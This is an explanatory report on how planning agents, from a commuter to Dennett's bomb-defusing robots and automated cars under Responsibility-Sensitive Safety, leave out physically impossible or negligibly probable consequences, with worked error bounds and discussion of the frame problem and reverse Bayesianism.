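# How agents use physical limits and negligible probabilities to narrow the consequences they consider

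## Why an agent leaves consequences out of its reasoning

An agent, which may be a person, a robot or a computer program, plans by working out what its actions might cause and choosing among them on that basis. Outside toy problems, an action has far too many possible consequences to go through, so every planner works from a shortened list. Agents do much of this shortening with two filters. They leave out whatever the laws of nature forbid, and they leave out events so unlikely that they treat them as impossible. Agents need both filters, but either can lead to a bad choice.

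### One decision, taken apart

A commuter walks to the station every morning. The road takes 25 minutes. Taking a steep flight of worn steps instead gets her there in 19 minutes when the gate at the bottom is open, and 29 when it is shut and she has to double back. The gate is open nine mornings out of ten.

An *outcome* is a possible state of the world after an action. Taking the steps has two outcomes so far, an open gate and a shut one. The *transition model* is the function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) writes T(s, a, s′) for the probability of reaching state s′ by taking action a in state s. In the commuter's model, the gate is open with probability 0.9 and shut with probability 0.1. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum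 of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If every minute of walking counts as a loss of one, the expected utility is 0.9 × (−19) + 0.1 × (−29) = −20 for the steps and −25 for the road, so the steps are better by five minutes. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet, for instance "take the steps, and go back to the road if the gate is shut".

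If each step of a twenty-step plan has ten possible outcomes, the plan has 10²⁰ possible histories, where a history is one complete run of outcomes from start to finish. A computer that checked a billion histories per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all for one fixed sequence of actions. Comparing that sequence with another would take even longer.

Planners can reduce this work because histories that arrive at the same state can share the rest of the calculation. The time to solve the problem then grows only polynomially with the number of states. But as Saisubramanian and Zilberstein point out, the number of states is often exponential in the number of variables that describe the problem. Thirty yes-or-no variables make more than a billion states. Planners therefore have to use *pruning*, which means leaving some outcomes out of the reasoning before weighing their value.

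Pruning can work because probability is rarely spread evenly across states. Druzdzel (2013) argues in *Some Properties of Joint Probability Distributions*, a 1990s paper put online much later, that the probabilities of states typically differ by orders of magnitude. The probability of a complete state is a product with one factor for each variable, so its logarithm is a sum, and sums of many terms tend towards a bell curve. When the logarithms follow a bell curve, the probabilities themselves vary widely. For example, ten independent yes-or-no variables, each with a 0.9 chance of its usual value, have 1,024 combinations, and the 56 most probable hold 93% of the probability. Druzdzel also examined 13 variables from ALARM, a medical model for monitoring patients under anaesthesia. The most probable of the 525,312 states had probability 0.52, the eleven most probable together had 0.75, and fewer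 than sixty together had 0.91.

The pattern weakens as the chances become more even. With a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9, the same 56 combinations account for only 38% of the total probability, and with fair coins or dice all states are equally likely. Even in ALARM, a planner that judged the remaining half a million states one by one would dismiss each as negligible, and so ignore 9% of the total probability.

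### Three ways for an outcome to go missing

The commuter does not consider arriving at the station in two seconds. The laws of nature, as she models them, do not allow it, and leaving it out on that ground is *physical exclusion*. The stakes make no difference here. An outcome with probability zero adds zero to the expected utility whatever finite value it has, so a planner can apply physical exclusion before it knows what anything is worth. (The model may have the physics wrong, which is the difficulty in the nuclear safety case below.)

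She also does not consider breaking a leg on the steps. This could happen, but its probability is *negligible*, which in this report means that it is above zero and the agent treats it as zero. The agent usually has a *threshold*, written ε, and ignores an outcome or a set of outcomes whose probability falls below it. *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (2013) uses such a threshold to let a planner skip the low-probability parts of its search. Here the stakes do matter, because an outcome contributes its probability times its value, and for any probability above zero, some value is large enough to make the product decisive. She can ignore one chance in 10,000 of muddy shoes, but perhaps not the same chance of a fracture. An agent that fixes ε before looking at the values assumes, without checking, that none of them is large enough to matter.

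A cutoff on the probability of single histories can discard all of them. If there are 10²⁰ equally likely histories, each has probability 10⁻²⁰, which is below any usable cutoff. Jensen and Andersen, in *Approximations in Bayesian Belief Universes for Knowledge-Based Systems* (posted in 2013 but dating from around 1990), avoided this by limiting the total probability discarded. Their program worked with large tables of joint probabilities for medical diagnosis. For each table, they fixed how much probability they were willing to lose, started with a cutoff equal to that amount, and halved the cutoff until the entries below it added up to no more than the allowed loss. The program then set those entries to zero.

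Finally, an agent may leave out an outcome because it never represented it. For example, the council may have removed the steps overnight. The commuter's model doesn't include this possibility, so she has not judged it impossible or improbable, and it has no probability in her model, not even zero. Lowering ε would therefore make her consider a broken leg again, but not the missing steps. More experience of the same sort may not help either. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes uncertainty caused by too little training, which more data reduce, from the inadequacy of a model whose structure cannot fit the world, which only a more expressive model reduces.

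Because of this problem, Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms underlie much of expected utility theory, held that his theory was valid only in small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* gives the two proverbs he used to distinguish small worlds from large ones. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world there are bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when a decision-maker's limited picture is an adequate small world for the decision at hand.

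Once the calculation is under way, these differences are hard to see, because a zero that means "cannot happen" looks the same as one that means "hardly ever happens". About two thirds of the 8,126 numbers that specified Jensen and Andersen's test network were zeros before any pruning, and pruning adds more.

### What an omission can cost

Let δ be the total probability of the outcomes that the agent drops for some action. Let A be the average value of the outcomes it keeps and B the average value of those it drops, each average weighted by probability. The true expected utility is

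U = (1 − δ)A + δB.

The agent that prunes sees only the kept outcomes. It scales their probabilities up so that they again sum to one, as Saisubramanian and Zilberstein do in their *reduced models* (transition models that keep only some of each action's outcomes), and so its estimate is A. The error is

A − U = A − (1 − δ)A − δB = δ(A − B).

If all values lie within a range R, then A and B cannot differ by more than R, so the error is at most δR. The scaling-up matters because without it the estimate would be (1 − δ)A. That would treat every dropped outcome as having a value of zero, and the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary.

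If pruning drops at most δ of the probability from each of two actions, then in the worst case it overestimates one action's value by δR and underestimates the other's by δR. An action that leads by more than 2δR after pruning is therefore still better when the dropped outcomes are included, but one with a smaller lead may not be. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding rule for estimates from any source. The option with the highest estimate is the best one whenever the true gap between the two best options exceeds twice the largest error, and otherwise it is worse than the best by at most twice that error. The factor of two also appears for whole policies in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024).

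Suppose that one descent of the steps in 10,000 ends in a broken leg, and that the commuter would count this as a loss of 100,000 minutes, roughly ten weeks. If she leaves the accident out of her reasoning, the steps are worth −20 minutes and the road −25, so she takes the steps. But the accident adds an expected loss of 100,000 / 10,000 = 10 minutes, which lowers the value of the steps to −30 and makes the road better by five minutes.

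Checking the bound would have shown her that ignoring the fall could change which route was better. With δ = 0.0001 and R at about 100,000 minutes, 2δR is 20. Only the steps have a dropped outcome here, so the relevant figure is δR, which is 10 and still exceeds the steps' lead of 5. The steps would be worth taking only if the chance of the fall were below one in 20,000. If the worst injury were a sprain that set her back a week, about 10,000 minutes, the expected loss would be one minute and she could ignore it. A threshold of one in 5,000 discards both the sprain and the fracture, but only the sprain is harmless to leave out.

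The algebra doesn't require the dropped outcomes to be rare, and some planners keep only the most probable outcome of each action. This can favor an option with a lower expected score, as in an example that Lee and colleagues use to make a different point. One computer program always scores 0.6. Another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and otherwise scores 0. The second program looks slightly better when judged by its most likely outcome, and it does beat the first more often than not, but its expected score is only about 0.31.

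The figure 2δR is a worst case, and often a very pessimistic one. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) points out that a model that is wrong by the same amount on every option still ranks them correctly, however large the error. If lightning is as likely to strike the commuter on the road as on the steps, she can ignore it when choosing between them, even though a strike would be terrible. Dropping an outcome is a problem when that outcome distinguishes the options. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein describe a robot on a pavement that slides into the street with probability 0.1 when it drives fast and 0.02 when it drives slowly. A reduced model without the slide omits the main reason to drive slowly. If a slide is equally bad at either speed, the model overrates fast driving by five times as much as slow driving.

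### Small omissions over many steps

So far the commuter has made one trip. If each trip carries an independent probability δ of an ignored outcome, the chance of getting through one trip without meeting any is 1 − δ, and the chance of getting through T trips is (1 − δ)^T. The chance of meeting at least one ignored outcome is therefore

1 − (1 − δ)^T.

This is close to Tδ for short runs and never exceeds it. With δ = 0.0001, it is about 1% after 100 trips and 9.5% after 1,000. It passes 50% shortly before the 7,000th trip and reaches about 63% after 10,000 trips, or one descent every working morning for about 43 years. Over a career, the commuter who never thinks about falling is therefore more likely than not to fall at least once, even though she is right each morning to think a fall very unlikely.

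Lobel and Parr give the general form of this in their work on the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning that bounds how far an agent can misjudge a policy's value when its transition model is wrong. They track the overlap, which is the probability that the true distribution over states and the model's predicted distribution have in common. If the overlap after one step is at least 1 − δ from every state, then after t steps it is at least (1 − δ)^t. Pruning outcomes with total probability δ and scaling up the rest leaves an overlap of exactly 1 − δ with the true distribution, so their result applies directly.

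*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses a pair of two-state worlds to prove that its error bound cannot be improved. In a version adapted to pruning, an agent earns one unit per step, and its pruned model leaves out a 1 in 10,000 chance, at every step, of falling into a state where it earns nothing from then on. Over 10,000 steps, the model predicts earnings of 10,000, but the true expectation is about 6,320. The older version of the lemma would have allowed an error of about 5,000 here instead of 3,680, because it counts the same lost probability again at each step. Over 30,000 steps, it allows an error larger than the most the agent could earn. Because the new bound is tight, the paper concludes that further gains have to come from what the model learns to get right, since refining the analysis can add little.

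### What the bound takes for granted

The bound assumes that the outcomes the agent keeps have the right relative probabilities and that δ covers everything else that can happen. If the agent's model omits a possible outcome, that outcome is in neither A nor the agent's δ, so the agent can compute a small error and still be wrong by any amount.

It also requires that the agent know δ. The agent can calculate δ without listing the consequences it drops, since δ is one minus the probability of those it keeps. But it needs sound probabilities to do this, and experience is a poor source of them for rare events. A commuter whose true risk of falling is 1 in 10,000 per descent has a 90% chance of making 1,000 descents without a fall, and her record would then match that of someone on perfectly safe steps.

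A value of δ that was right at the start can also become wrong as evidence comes in. Jensen and Andersen encountered this problem in their diagnostic network. Their quantity of interest is the probability of a disease, so R is one, and they derive the same identity, in which the error is the probability of the dropped cases given the patient's findings, times the difference those cases make. If the dropped cases have a probability of 0.1% before any findings come in, and a patient then has a combination of findings with a probability of 0.04% in the pruned model, the dropped cases could, at worst, account for about 71% of the probability that remains, because rare cases are likely to produce unusual findings.

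In practice, for removals of up to 0.1%, the largest errors that Jensen and Andersen measured on a typical case were about a thousand times smaller than the worst-case bound they had computed for it. At 0.1%, pruning the network and compressing its tables cut one version from 7.2 megabytes to 0.6, and the time for a round of inference from 175 seconds to 6. If a patient's findings lie wholly within the dropped cases, the probabilities in the pruned network sum to zero, so the program can detect this and go back to a fuller version.

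Finally, R has to be finite. The commuter's worst outcome is a loss of 100,000 minutes, so a small enough δ makes δR negligible. If the values have no limit, as in the St Petersburg game, δR is infinite for every δ above zero and the bound is useless.

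## Dennett's robots: deciding which effects an action can have

The commuter could compare two routes because she already had a list of outcomes: an open gate, a shut gate, or a fall. An agent that has to make its own list must first work out what its action will change. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this difficulty in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots.

### A battery, a wagon and a bomb

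The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. It works out that pulling the wagon from the room will bring the battery out, and does so. The bomb is also on the wagon, so it comes out too. R1 knows where the bomb is, but it checks only whether the action will achieve its goal, so it doesn't infer that pulling the wagon will also move the bomb.

Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before acting. R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon will not change the color of the walls. The bomb explodes while R1D1 is proving that the wheels will make more turns than there are wheels on the wagon. Its deductions are sound but endless, and nothing leads it to consider the bomb before the walls.

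The designers give R2D1 a method of tagging each consequence as relevant or irrelevant. R2D1 sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences one by one to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off. Even if every tag is correct, R2D1 has to derive a consequence before it can tag it, so it does all of R1D1's work and the tagging as well.

Ruling out physically impossible effects and those below a probability threshold would not have saved R1D1, because it is overwhelmed by effects that are certain to happen. Dennett makes this point by granting R1D1 perfect knowledge of the probabilities. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, with probability 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. Only the bomb matters, but R1D1 cannot tell that from the probability.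 A threshold of one in 1,000 would exclude the elephants but still leave R1D1 to consider the noise, the walls and the wheels.

### Proving that nothing else has changed

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had encountered a narrower problem in 1969, when they tried to make a computer plan by logical proof. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) explains it with toy blocks. Block B is on block A, and nothing is on B, C or D. A robot has to get A onto C and D onto A. The obvious plan is to take B off A, then put A on C and D on A.

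To prove that the plan works, the robot uses rules for the effects of its actions. One rule implies that A is clear once B is off it. C must also be clear before A can go onto it. C was clear at the start, and nobody has touched it, but the robot cannot prove that it is still clear because the rules cover only what an action changes. Logically, lifting B could have dropped something onto C.

McCarthy and Hayes filled the gap with *frame axioms*, which state what an action does not change. For example, taking B off A does not affect whether C is clear, and painting a block does not move it. There can be as many axioms as the number of actions multiplied by the number of changeable facts. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 changeable facts, in which each action changes five facts, would need 500 rules for what changes and 99,500 for what does not. The *frame problem*, in its original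 sense, is how to express those 99,500 rules more briefly.

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter found one that needs a single axiom per fact, the *successor-state axiom*. It has the form

F holds after action a if and only if a makes F true, or F held before and a does not make F false.

For the blocks, if a block can go onto another only from the table, the axiom for "clear" is

Clear(x) after a ⇔ [a takes a block off x] or [Clear(x) before a, and a does not put a block on x].

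When the robot takes B off A, block A becomes clear by the left-hand condition. Block C remains clear by the right-hand condition, because it was clear before and the robot put nothing on it. When the robot then puts A on C, neither condition holds for C, so C is no longer clear. The same axiom covers both change and lack of change, for every block and every action. The household robot needs 1,000 axioms. Each must still name the actions that affect its fact, so their total length grows with the number of effects, here 500, but no longer with A × F.

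The saving comes from the words "if and only if". By using them, the designers claim to have listed every way in which the fact can change. Suppose R1's designers list pulling the wagon among the actions that bring the battery out, but for the bomb list only carrying it out by hand. R1 can then prove that the bomb will stay in the room when the wagon is pulled out, which is false because the bomb is on the wagon. With effect rules alone, R1 could have proved neither this nor the opposite. The designers can fix the axiom by adding a clause under which an object also leaves the room when the thing it rests on does. Logicians call such indirect effects *ramifications*. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes them among the things that a full solution must handle, together with simultaneous actions, chance effects and continuous change.

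### The physics behind the shortcut

The axioms are short because they assume that things stay as they are unless something acts on them, and that most actions affect a few nearby things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first assumption the common sense law of inertia. A planner that relies on it is using physical exclusion. It rules out the walls changing color when the wagon moves because nothing in its model connects the two.

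This inertia is cruder than Newton's because it assumes that things stay as they are unless something acts on them. A freely rolling ball keeps changing its position with nothing pushing it, and the clock on the bomb runs down while R1D1 thinks. A planner has to model such processes separately, or it will treat them as standing still. Locality also has exceptions, usually involving physical connections. Whatever rests on, sits in or hangs from a moving object moves with it. A robot that checked only these connections would have found the bomb quickly.

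The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that the assumption has any basis. Some actions, such as a detonation, change nearly everything nearby. He also asked what it means for "most" facts to stay the same, since the count depends on which facts one admits. Call a particle a "fridgeon" if Fodor's refrigerator is switched on. Flipping the switch then changes a property of every particle in the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that logicians can easily write this effect in a line, but this does not explain why fridgeons should not count when we say that most things stay the same. The designer decides what counts by choosing a vocabulary in which actions have few effects, and the shortcut is only as good as that choice.

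### Leaks, missing oars and sea monsters

So far the robot's actions have always worked, but a rule such as "rowing takes the passengers across" holds only if the boat has oars, has no hole in it, is not chained to the bank, and so on. Nobody can list everything that might stop an action from working. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

McCarthy illustrated it with a well-known puzzle, which Dennett retells. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, because the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When told he can't use a bridge, the solver proposes a helicopter. When he hears the intended answer, he objects that the boat might leak or lack oars, and later that a sea monster might swallow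 it. Adding a sentence to the puzzle can block each objection, but he will always have another.

People deal with this by *default reasoning*. They assume that the boat is sound unless they know otherwise, and they withdraw that assumption if they learn that it has a hole. Classical logic cannot reproduce this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. From around 1980, McCarthy, Reiter and others therefore developed *non-monotonic* logics, in which new information can cancel old conclusions. In Reiter's default logic, as Gryz presents it, one rule schema replaces all the frame axioms. It lets the reasoner conclude that a fact that holds now will still hold after the action, provided that this is consistent with everything else.

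A default differs from a negligible probability because the reasoner assumes there is no sea monster without estimating the chance of one. McCarthy doubted that such a probability exists, because the puzzle's situation as a whole has no probability from which to derive the chance of a bridge. Defaults let the agent reason without statistics, but they give it no δ, and so no error bound δR. A pure default reasoner also ignores the stakes, assuming the boat is sound whether a leak would mean wet feet or drowning. Learning that one boat in five leaks would not change that assumption, because it does not contradict this boat's being sound.

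The lack of numbers also causes trouble when defaults conflict. In the *Yale shooting problem*, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. By default guns stay loaded and people stay alive, but here one of these defaults must fail. McCarthy's method, *circumscription*, selects the story with the fewest abnormal changes, but two stories tie for fewest, one in which Fred dies and one in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred lives. Successor-state axioms rule out the second story because waiting is not on the list of actions that unload a gun, but this again relies on somebody having declared the list complete.

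Gryz concluded in 2013 that no attempt to rescue the non-monotonic solutions from this example had fully succeeded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the logical frame problem as more or less solved, but claims only that the existing solutions are adequate for logic-based AI research. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a solution must cover.

### A dispute over the name

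Dennett knew that he was using "frame problem", the logicians' term, for something larger. He apologized to McCarthy and Hayes, but argued that the name should go to whatever difficulty remains after the technical fixes. McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, wanted to keep the name for the narrow question, which he thought formal non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved. He liked McDermott's name, the "prediction problem", for the general task of expressing the consequences of actions and events. He also objected to Dennett's image of a walking encyclopedia that steps off a cliff despite knowing about cliffs, because an encyclopedia would need a mechanism for drawing conclusions from its contents before it could walk. He agreed with almost everything else in Dennett's paper.

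Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, is harsher on the philosophers. He holds that they have applied the name to a set of supposedly fundamental objections to computational models of the mind that are only superficially related to the original problem. Fodor was a main target of such complaints. He had described the frame problem as Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking, and argued that no fact can be ruled irrelevant in advance. Hayes replied that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas".

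The critics have a good case about R2D1, because no sensible program lists what it is ignoring. McDermott described the usual practice as letting sleeping dogs lie: the program updates the facts it knows its action changes and leaves the rest of its memory unexamined and unchanged. Ignoring a fact this way takes no computation, so R2D1's paralysis results from a flaw in its design rather than from a general feature of reasoning.

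But the practice repeats R1's mistake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and updates the cup's position. If a spoon was in the cup, the robot now has the wrong position for the spoon, because its goal did not involve a spoon and it did not check. A more careful robot could look up what the cup contains, but it would need some way to decide which lookups are worth making. Logic provides a compact way to write down the side effects the robot's designer has thought of, but not a way to decide which ones to consider. So McCarthy and Lormand are right that Dennett changed the subject, but he is right that his problem remains after theirs is solved. Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, distinguishes the two as the Narrow and the Generalized Frame Problem, and argues that the general one is still open and needs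 restating before anyone can solve it.

One reply to Fodor is that people overlook side effects too, so a robot may stop checking for them at a reasonable point and accept some errors. Fodor answered that this leaves open where that point is.

### Choosing what to represent

A theory from cognitive science offers a criterion for that point. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that a planner first chooses a simplified model of its task, which they call a *construal*, and then plans inside it. The task contains N cause-effect relationships φ₁, …, φ_N, such as "walking into the couch stops you". A construal c is a subset of them, and its transition model is their product, rescaled to sum to one:

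P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(s′ | s, a), over the φᵢ in c.

The planner finds the best plan π_c under P_c, but carries it out in the real world, where the omitted effects still operate. The *value of representation* is therefore

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where U(π_c) is the expected utility of the plan under the true transition model, and |c|, the number of effects in the construal, stands for the mental cost of holding it. The best construal is the one with the highest VOR.

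Suppose that in R1's room an explosion is worth −100, leaving the battery behind is worth 0, and rescuing it after lifting the bomb off the wagon is worth 45. If R1 represents only that the battery moves with the wagon, it pulls the wagon out at once, the bomb explodes, and the VOR is −100 − 1 = −101. If it also represents that the bomb moves with the wagon, it lifts the bomb off first, and the VOR is 45 − 2 = 43. Adding the color of the walls doesn't change the plan and lowers the VOR to 42. If R1 represents no effects, it sees no way to get the battery and the VOR is 0, which is still much better than the −101 it gets by representing only the battery's movement.

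An effect is therefore worth considering if doing so improves the plan, whatever the effect's probability. This differs from fixing a threshold ε before looking at the values. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the idea to overtaking on a road, where a driver who represents only the car she is passing may plan a maneuver that hits another car in the passing lane.

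Ho and colleagues tested whether people simplify in this way. In their first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes on an 11 × 11 grid. Each maze had fixed walls in the middle and seven movable obstacles, all in plain view. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Of the 84 obstacles, people reported high awareness of most that the model was likely to include. This association would almost never arise by chance (p ≈ 0.0000016).

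To test whether people simply remember the obstacles they passed, the researchers ran a further experiment with 156 participants. They used four mazes containing obstacles that were far from the best route but determined which route was best. The obstacles disappeared once a participant began to move, so people had to plan beforehand. Half of the participants then saw two possible positions and had to pick the one where an obstacle had been. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

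Two control groups saw the same patterns without planning. One watched for a red dot, and the other followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's path. The model still helped predict the planners' answers after the researchers controlled for what these groups remembered. In another version, people had to uncover obstacles with the mouse before moving, and they tended to uncover the ones the model includes.

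The researchers also compared the model with ten rival explanations, including ordinary search through sequences of moves and various distances on the grid. They removed each predictor in turn from a combined statistical model and measured how much the fit worsened. For awareness in the first experiment, distance from the path a person took mattered more than construal: removing it worsened the fit by 1,080, compared with 499 for construal. In the mazes with distant but decisive obstacles, construal mattered more (484, compared with 72 for distance). These results are good evidence that people leave out what does not affect their plan, at least when everything they might need is on the screen.

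Computing U(π_c) requires the true transition model, which already includes the bomb. Ho and colleagues obtained their predictions by trying every subset of obstacles, which means solving 128 planning problems for a maze with seven obstacles and would mean solving over a billion for one with thirty. They say this is a standard for judging construals, not an account of how a mind finds them. An agent that followed the procedure literally would, like R2D1, still be working out what to ignore when it needed to act.

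### When an unrepresented outcome turns up

Whatever method an agent uses, some outcome will eventually occur that its model excluded or never contained. Bayes' rule, the usual method of revising beliefs, doesn't help then, because it multiplies old probabilities by factors that reflect the evidence, and a probability of zero stays zero.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) introduces a theory of how agents revise their beliefs when they become aware of new possibilities. One of its introductory examples is about French doctors in Panama, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and about the fever, but they gave no probability to a link between them.

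In the theory, a state assigns one consequence to every available act. With two acts and two consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two. Discovering a link, as with the mosquitoes, adds no states but gives some existing ones a probability above zero for the first time.

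Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery doesn't alter the agent's preferences between acts that differ only in the old states. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility, this implies that the old states keep their relative probabilities. For a new consequence or link,

π(s) / π(s′) = π*(s) / π*(s′)

for any two states s and s′ that the agent already thought possible, where π is the old probability and π* the new one. (For a new act, the same holds for the groups of states into which the old ones have split.) If the new states receive a total probability q, every old probability shrinks by the factor 1 − q. This exactly undoes the scaling-up in a reduced model.

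Suppose the commuter reads a notice that the council will sometimes remove the steps for repair, and she assigns a probability of 0.02 to their being missing on any given morning. Her probability for an open gate falls from 0.9 to 0.882 and her probability for a shut one from 0.1 to 0.098, so the ratio is still nine to one. If missing steps mean a walk of 35 minutes, the expected utility of taking the steps, again leaving out the fall, drops from −20 to −20.3, which is still better than −25 for the road. She would switch to the road only if the probability of missing steps were above one third.

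The theory does not supply the 0.02. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows that if the consequences of different acts are statistically independent, the agent can work out the whole new distribution once it knows how likely each act is to have its newly discovered consequences, but it must still learn those probabilities from somewhere else. Independence also often fails. For example, the risks of catching HIV from a shared needle and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is.

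Chambers and Hayashi (2018) prove in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a comment on the theory, that it rules out very little observable behavior. After a person discovers a new consequence, the theory allows any reversal of their preferences among the feasible actions, even if an observer can tell how they rank the consequences. However, Chakravarty and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and others whose results fit the theory. A discovery may also rule out some of the old states. If the notice added that the gate would stay open from now on, the commuter should drop the shut gate from her list. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to such discoveries.

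## Automated cars: physical limits on what other road users can do

The agent in Karni and Vierø's theory revises its beliefs after it encounters an outcome it had left out. An automated car travelling at 70 km/h may not be able to do this, so its designers have to decide beforehand what the people and vehicles around it might do in the next few seconds, and which of those possibilities the planner may ignore.

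An automated car has to ignore some of the things other road users could do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a highway with other cars on every side. If its neighbors swerve into it, it cannot avoid a crash, and the only way to avoid ever being in that position is to stay in the parking lot. The three researchers, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed that an automated car should never cause an accident and should leave enough room to absorb the reasonable mistakes of others. They called their rules *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) and based them on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

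Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose rules and proofs because road testing would take too long. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and the researchers thought society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours takes about 30 billion miles of driving at 30 miles per hour, and any change to the planning software means starting again.

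### The safe following distance

Take two cars in one lane, the rear one at speed v_r and the front one at v_f. RSS asks how large the gap must be for the rear car to avoid a collision even if the front car brakes as hard as the model allows, while the rear car reacts late and brakes weakly. The answer is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if this is negative.

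Here ρ is the rear car's response time, and v_r·ρ is the distance it covers in that time at its original speed. The rules allow it to accelerate at up to a_acc before it responds, which adds ½·a_acc·ρ² and raises its speed to v_r + ρ·a_acc. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2b), so the third term is the rear car's braking distance at b_min, the weakest braking the rules permit. The last term is the front car's braking distance at b_max, the hardest braking the rear car has to expect. It is subtracted from the required gap because the front car also moves forward while it brakes.

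Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a_acc = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The first three terms are 10, 0.4 and 57.8 m, and subtracting the fourth, 25 m, gives a safe gap of about 43 m.

If the gap becomes smaller than d_min, the rear car must start braking within ρ and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over time that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than b_max or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also proves that no collisions occur for motion along the lane, using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

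The rules also greatly reduce computation. With ten other cars nearby and five possible maneuvers for each, there are almost ten million combinations. An RSS planner checks the ten cars one at a time, calculates a limit on its car's acceleration for each, and applies the lowest. This works because the rules never conflict. If they also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once, and the planner would have to consider all the vehicles together.

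### What the braking limit leaves out

If the front car runs into a stationary truck, it stops almost on the spot instead of over 25 m, so the safe gap grows from 43 m to 68 m. A rear car that was following at 43 m and does no more than the rules require hits the wreck at about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

The limit b_max excluded this outcome, but it is physically possible. Friction limits braking to roughly the acceleration of gravity (9.8 m/s²) on a good dry road, but a car that hits something can stop faster than that. Even for ordinary braking, 8 m/s² is below what tires can achieve, and using 9.8 m/s² instead would increase the gap to 48 m.

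Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the front car may be physically able to brake harder than b_max, the limit the rear car assumes, and that if it does, the proof fails and there might be an accident. A higher b_max would cover more of what real cars do. But with b_max set to infinity, a driver has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which they say does not allow a normal flow of traffic. In the example, the gap would then be 68 m. If cars are 5 m long, a lane at 20 m/s carries about 1,500 cars an hour with 43 m gaps and just under 1,000 with 68 m gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the parameters at "reasonable" values.

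The value of b_max therefore depends partly on how much traffic a society wants to move and how much risk it accepts, even though it looks like a physical constant in the formula. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a similar point about RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving, which it calls fundamentally social. Some planners also exclude behavior based on who would be to blame. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes work by Althoff and others, who calculate the areas that other road users can reach but leave out behavior for which the other party alone would be responsible. This exclusion is based on responsibility rather than physical limits or probability, and it is a poor guide to harm, since a head-on collision is just as deadly when the other driver is at fault. RSS reduces this problem by also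 requiring a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

The formula has some slack because it also assumes the worst about the rear car. If the rear car holds its speed for the half second and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 35 m and misses the wreck even from 43 m back. The proof does not guarantee this, and a wet road would eliminate the margin.

### How IEEE 2846 defines "reasonably foreseeable"

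In April 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 2846, a standard for such assumptions. It requires designers to consider the "reasonably foreseeable" behavior of other road users. IEEE (2022), a presentation of the draft standard by its working group, defines this as behavior that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

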